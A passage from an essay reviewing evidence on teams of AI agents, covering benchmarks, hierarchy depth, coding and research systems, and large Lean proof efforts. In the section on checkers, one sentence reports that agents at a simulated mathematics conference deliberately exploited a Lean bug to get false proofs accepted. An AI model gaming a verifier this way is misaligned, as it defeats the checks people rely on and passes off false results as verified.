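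Other results suggest that more capable models are better at teamwork. In Li and colleagues' study, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could not benefit from discussion, while larger ones could. Training also matters. Two other models that Zarov and colleagues put into the same organisation did worse than they had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, whereas the model trained to work in it did better on 12. The other two may just have been unfamiliar with the tools, but training can fix that too.

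Claude's results on BrowseComp also count against a universal threshold at 45%. A single agent already scored far above that, yet the benefit of using a team grew from 2.8 points to 5.3 as the models improved. Using a team removed about a sixth of the single agent's failures with Opus 4.6 and nearly half with Mythos 5.

Theorists disagree as well, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to their assumptions. Tran and Kiela argue that a summary can never contain more information than the original, so an agent that sees everything should do at least as well as a team that passes summaries. In their tests on questions that take several steps of reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that this result covers only the models and reasoning tasks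 they tested. Other researchers prove that a team's relative advantage grows without bound as tasks get longer, and one group completed a million-step task without an error by giving agents a single step at a time. An agent that didn't correct its mistakes could make no more than about seven errors per ten million steps to have an even chance of finishing such a task.

The sceptics' theorems assume that an agent's accuracy at each step does not depend on how much is already in its context. But real models tend to get worse as their context fills with their own mistakes. If developers fix this, one of the best reasons for dividing up long tasks will disappear. Teams would still save time, and could still combine different models or information that no single agent has. As models improve, a single agent will probably become able to do any given task, but a team may still be useful for harder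 ones.

### Almost no evidence on depth

Hardly any of this evidence concerns groups of groups. The centralised teams in Kim and colleagues' study have two levels, an orchestrator and its workers, and the researchers did not test a third. They did find something relevant to hierarchies, which is that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three families of models.

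Studies that compare hierarchies with flat teams have produced conflicting results. In *OrgAgent* (2026), a team organised like a company generally beat both a flat team and a single agent, and often used fewer tokens. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that agents that organised themselves outperformed teams with a structure designed in advance. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) suggests that such results conflict because most comparisons change the prompts, roles and tools along with the hierarchy, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. Its own experiment keeps those things fixed and changes a single link of authority between a manager and the workers. This isolates the effect of management better, but doesn't show how the number of levels in a hierarchy affects performance.

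Two studies measured the depth that teams arrived at by themselves. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, teams of 32 or 64 agents formed slightly longer chains of dependence when tasks were harder. The average length rose from 1.22 on the easiest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest, while the quality of the work fell sharply. The extra depth may have helped, but we can't tell without matching teams that stayed flat.

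In Zarov and colleagues' experiment, the chief executive at first supervised everyone directly. As training went on, it hired more lead engineers, whose share of hires in software-building tasks rose from about 1% to 11%. In teams with a lead, the chief executive looked at the other specialists' work 89% less than in teams without one. This saved the chief executive's attention, as theories of hierarchy predict, but the leads were not mainly managers. They did twice as much of the building as their colleagues, who tested and extended what the leads made. Coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one hire and 30% in teams with eight. If every pair of agents had talked as much as the two agents in the smallest team did, the nine agents in a team with eight hires would have spent 96% of their time on coordination.

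The middle layer appeared while the agents were also learning to review one another's work and divide tasks differently, so the layer's separate effect on their scores is unknown. A lead with a few helpers inside a team of nine is also very different from a hierarchy of groups that each act as one agent.

None of these experiments varies the number of levels while holding the number of agents fixed. It would be fairly easy to compare 40 copies of a model working as one orchestrator with 39 workers against 40 copies working in four levels of 1, 3, 9 and 27, with the same tools and the same total budget. The test would need to include tasks whose reports are too long for any one agent to read, since in Liu and colleagues' theory a hierarchy has an advantage only on such tasks.

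## Large agent systems in use

Companies already run teams of AI agents on projects too large for any one agent to read in full, such as a web browser with over a million lines of code and a 13-million-line proof. Most of the published accounts come from the people who built the teams. These accounts mainly describe successes, but they also describe what went wrong and how the builders fixed it.

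### A lead agent with helpers

Anthropic's research feature, which the company described in June 2025, answers questions by searching the web. It uses a two-level hierarchy in which a lead agent plans the search and gives parts of it to subagents, usually three to five at once. The subagents return their findings to the lead, which either writes an answer or starts more searches. Another agent then adds citations to the answer.

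According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the task among its members, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

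The team also used far more computing. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single-agent figure. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A single agent cannot always make good use of more tokens, because its context window fills up. Some of the gain may therefore require more than one agent, but the test does not show how much. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7.

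Some early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's shortage of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead to give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries, and to use only one agent for simple questions. Human testers noticed that the agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, a bias the automatic tests had missed.

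### Coding teams with and without managers

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, began with agents of equal rank. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Only one agent could change the file at a time, and some failed to release it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

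Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed the queue, but the agents chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the hard ones.

The version that worked has planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task and ignores the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Hundreds of workers spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor had first tried a single agent, which could not handle a project of that size, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post.

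Lin gives the browser's size but no measure of how well it works. The agents used trillions of tokens. They sometimes ran far too long, and they still needed regular fresh starts to keep from drifting off course.

Agents of equal rank can sometimes succeed without a leader. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with no lead agent, write a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. As Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

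Two differences may explain why Carlini's 16 equal agents succeeded where Cursor's 20 struggled. Carlini's agents did not queue for a single file, and they had a large collection of tests, so an agent could pick a failing test and work on it without anyone having to decide what the project needed next. The two companies also used different models on different projects, so this explanation is only plausible.

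The arrangement broke down when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had compiled. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

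A good checker can therefore make it possible to split a task into parts when it couldn't be split before. But this method needed a compiler that already worked, and most new projects have no finished version to compare against.

Carlini thinks the compiler nearly reached the limits of the model. Fixing one thing often broke another, and the code it generated ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The limit had still risen with the newer model, since the previous one, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

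### A million votes

MAKER, a 2025 system, takes the division of work to an extreme. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage. A larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that makes every move a separate subtask. Several agents propose the next move, and the system collects votes until one move leads every other by a fixed number. It discards answers whose form suggests a problem, because such answers tend to contain errors that agents share.

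Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. Each vote of lead then multiplies the odds that the leading move is right by p/(1 − p). If the system stops at a lead of k, the chance of choosing the right move is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99%, the results are:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle | Total votes |
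|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead from three to four requires a third more votes and makes success nearly certain where failure had been likely. A puzzle with 30 discs takes 1,024 times as many moves as one with 20, but a lead of six would give a 99.9% chance of finishing it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as a practical example of the general principle that small, separately checked steps allow a chain of work far longer than one agent could complete.

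The puzzle suits this method unusually well. An agent needs to know only the position of the discs and the previous move, so a fresh agent can take over without reading the history. Each position on the shortest path has exactly one right move, which makes votes easy to compare. A short, well-known rule always gives that move, so the agents need to be reliable but not inventive. An ordinary program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle.

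Most long projects have none of these properties. Two good designs for a program rarely match word for word, so a simple vote could not combine them. MAKER would also probably fail if the model chose a wrong move more often than the right one in just one of the million positions, which is the usual weakness of voting.

### Proofs by thousands of agents

The largest documented agent teams work on mathematics. Many write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the agents had to spell out a known argument in enough detail for a computer to check. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days, generated about six billion output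 tokens and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed. Agents lost track of what depended on what and duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a group at Columbia University. The platform records each statement together with the smaller statements its proof relies on. Agents could look up which statements were ready to prove, much as Carlini's agents could look up which tests were failing. DAPLab credits the platform with making the proof possible.

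Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether an unproved statement is worth attempting. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents therefore usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. In one case, an agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the proof relied on a theorem expected to take months.

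Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that achieved the same result without Prove2Me. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the earlier project, used a third of the tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long. But it used a newer model and started with a list of 59 milestones and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more agents.

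A human manager who spent one minute with each of 999 helpers would need nearly 17 hours to see them all once. The agents relied on a shared database instead, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Hardware caused trouble much earlier than communication did. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin and colleagues solved this by giving every agent its own virtual machine.

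OpenAI used about ten times as many agents on a problem nobody had solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered about this for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*, the agents tried different approaches, exchanged findings and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to combine promising ideas.

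The proof took 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

There is also a dispute over how much the run relied on other people's work. In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarises the complaint of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its agents after hearing about this work. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says the company did not answer when asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions.

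### Agents, model or checker

OpenAI itself gives much of the credit to the model. It launched the effort after hearing rumours of other solutions and seeing a "step change in performance" in an internal model (quoted by Willison).

A month later, the company released 372 results that solved or made substantial progress on open problems. Almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result took about three hours of computing and very roughly one to 20 million tokens. Each of the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem therefore wrote about as much as one agent wrote to produce an entire result in October.

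These results are good evidence that a strong model can solve many open problems without a team, but not that it could have solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten produced no result to publish. Navier–Stokes may be one of the harder problems that justify the expense of a team.

Running 10,000 agents separately, each with the same share of tokens, would test whether the agents needed to communicate. If they also found a proof, the messages were not essential, and the team's main advantage was making more attempts. Giving one agent the same total amount of computing would be a less practical test, because at the same speed it would need about 100 years.

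*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) tested how much elaborate organisation helps when a computer can check every attempt. The most capable system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, so the more elaborate organisation lowered the cost of the hardest ones but didn't increase the number solved.

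Checkers can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a bug let Lean accept a false proof only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. The more attempts a team makes, the more likely it is to stumble on such a bug, and agents at the simulated mathematics conference exploited one deliberately. Anthropic also ran its first Fermat proof through two independent checkers.

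Outside mathematics, independent tests of teams are rare. The testing company Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and in teams. A lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports these average scores and costs per application:

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Single agent's cost | Team's cost |
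|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort is statistically significant. Letting a single Sol agent reason longer raised its score more than adding a team did, though it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Most of a team's extra cost came from repeatedly sending each subagent its own copy of the specification and its notes. At maximum effort, Opus's teams took longer than its single agents (174 minutes compared with 75) because the lead sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

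Vals AI ran each arrangement only once, and scores above 90% leave a team little room to improve. Even so, the results are far less impressive than those the builders report. Selective publication probably explains part of the difference, since a company is more likely to publish a proof of a famous theorem than a finding that a team cost five times as much for no clear gain.

### How deep the hierarchies go

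All of these systems have few levels. The compiler team and MAKER have one level of agents. The research feature, the thousand-agent Fermat team and the teams that Vals AI tested have two. Cursor's system has at least three, because planners can create sub-planners, but Lin does not say how many levels formed or how well the system would have worked without them. Cursor removed an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, because it caused delays and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

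These systems have few levels partly by design. Vals AI did not allow subagents to create their own subagents, so it did not test whether a third level would have helped. The thousand-agent team still resembles the broad structure with few layers that Genewein and colleagues predict for AI organisations.

Cursor's hierarchy also differs from recursive combination in that planners pass tasks down, but workers put their finished code straight into the shared project instead of sending it back up through the planners. The Fermat agents likewise submitted proofs to a shared collection, where Lean checked them. No agent had to summarize a group's work for the level above, so nothing was lost that way. This works because a computer can test whether new code or a new proof fits with the rest. Anthropic's research feature has no such test, so its lead agent relies on what the subagents include in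 their reports.
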